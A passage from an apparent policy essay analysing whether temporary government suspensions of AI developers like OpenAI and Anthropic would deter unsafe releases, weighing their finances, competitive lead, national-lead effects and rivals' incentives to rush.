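OpenAI is more exposed because it already spends much more than it earns. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, and Dina cites $13.5 billion. OpenAI has also cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026). A 180-day ban would cost it about that much in lost revenue, just when investors had a new reason for doubt. OpenAI could probably raise enough to get through a 30-day ban, but a 180-day ban might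 lead its investors to stop funding it, as Cruise's owner eventually did after Cruise lost its permits.

The small developer would have $14 million left after 30 days and nothing after 100. Corinthian could not manage even a 21-day delay in its payments. A standard suspension of 90 or 180 days would cost Anthropic money but put many small companies out of business, even if their conduct was the same. A regulator could set shorter bans for poorer companies, but the threat to them would then be weaker.

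The developer in the earlier deterrence example earned $20 million a day, while Anthropic's revenue was $184 million a day in the third quarter. If Anthropic could avoid few of its costs, a 90-day ban would cost it nearly $17 billion, not counting customers who never return. The example required a loss of about that size for deterrence if a ban followed every disaster. But a company as large as Anthropic also gains more by releasing a model early. If that gain is ten times as large as in the example, the ban deters no better than before.

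A developer with $200 billion can pay a very large fine, so Anthropic hardly fits the argument that a suspension can take wealth that a fine can't. The argument applies better to OpenAI, whose value lies mostly in future sales, but a long ban would also be more likely to ruin OpenAI.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could again impose restrictions like June's, and that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that the threat of restrictions affects how Anthropic prepares its releases.

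### The fear of losing the lead

Developers often argue that they can't slow down alone because less careful rivals would overtake them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that it considers any broader slowing of AI development pointless unless the whole industry takes part. The same argument applies to a suspension, which slows one company while the others carry on.

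OpenAI's revenue grew by around 50% from the second quarter to the third, Landymore reports. Suppose that growth continued while Anthropic was banned for 90 days, and Anthropic then returned with its old revenue of $17 billion a quarter. OpenAI would have grown from $10 billion a quarter to $15 billion, and after a 180-day ban it would be ahead with $22.5 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October suggests slower growth than this, but a long ban could still cost a market leader its lead in sales.

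The argument is much weaker for technology. If the ban allows internal use, researchers keep working and may have more computers than before. Only a ban that also covers training would set the developer's research back, by roughly the length of the ban.

A suspension could shrink a company's lead without shrinking its country's. If the United States suspended only Anthropic, Chinese developers would not catch up with OpenAI or Google any sooner, because both would still be working. The country's lead is more likely to shrink if the suspended company is far ahead of the other American developers, or if the government suspends several of them at once over a single flaw. Chinese developers could also win customers abroad during a suspension, as Z.ai may have done during the June ban.

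Part of the objection goes away if every developer must run the same tests and faces the same suspension for skipping one, because a careful developer then need not fear losing to a careless one. The suspended developer still loses ground, but that loss is the penalty. Although the rule should cover every developer, only the offender should be suspended, unlike in China's freeze on all robotaxi companies. A government can apply such a rule to foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does, but it has little power over a model that its citizens download from abroad.

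A suspension may also tempt rivals to rush their releases. Thousands of large customers would be looking for a new supplier, so a competitor could earn a great deal by bringing a release forward a few weeks, and might skip a test to do it. The regulator would have to inspect the remaining developers more closely during the suspension.
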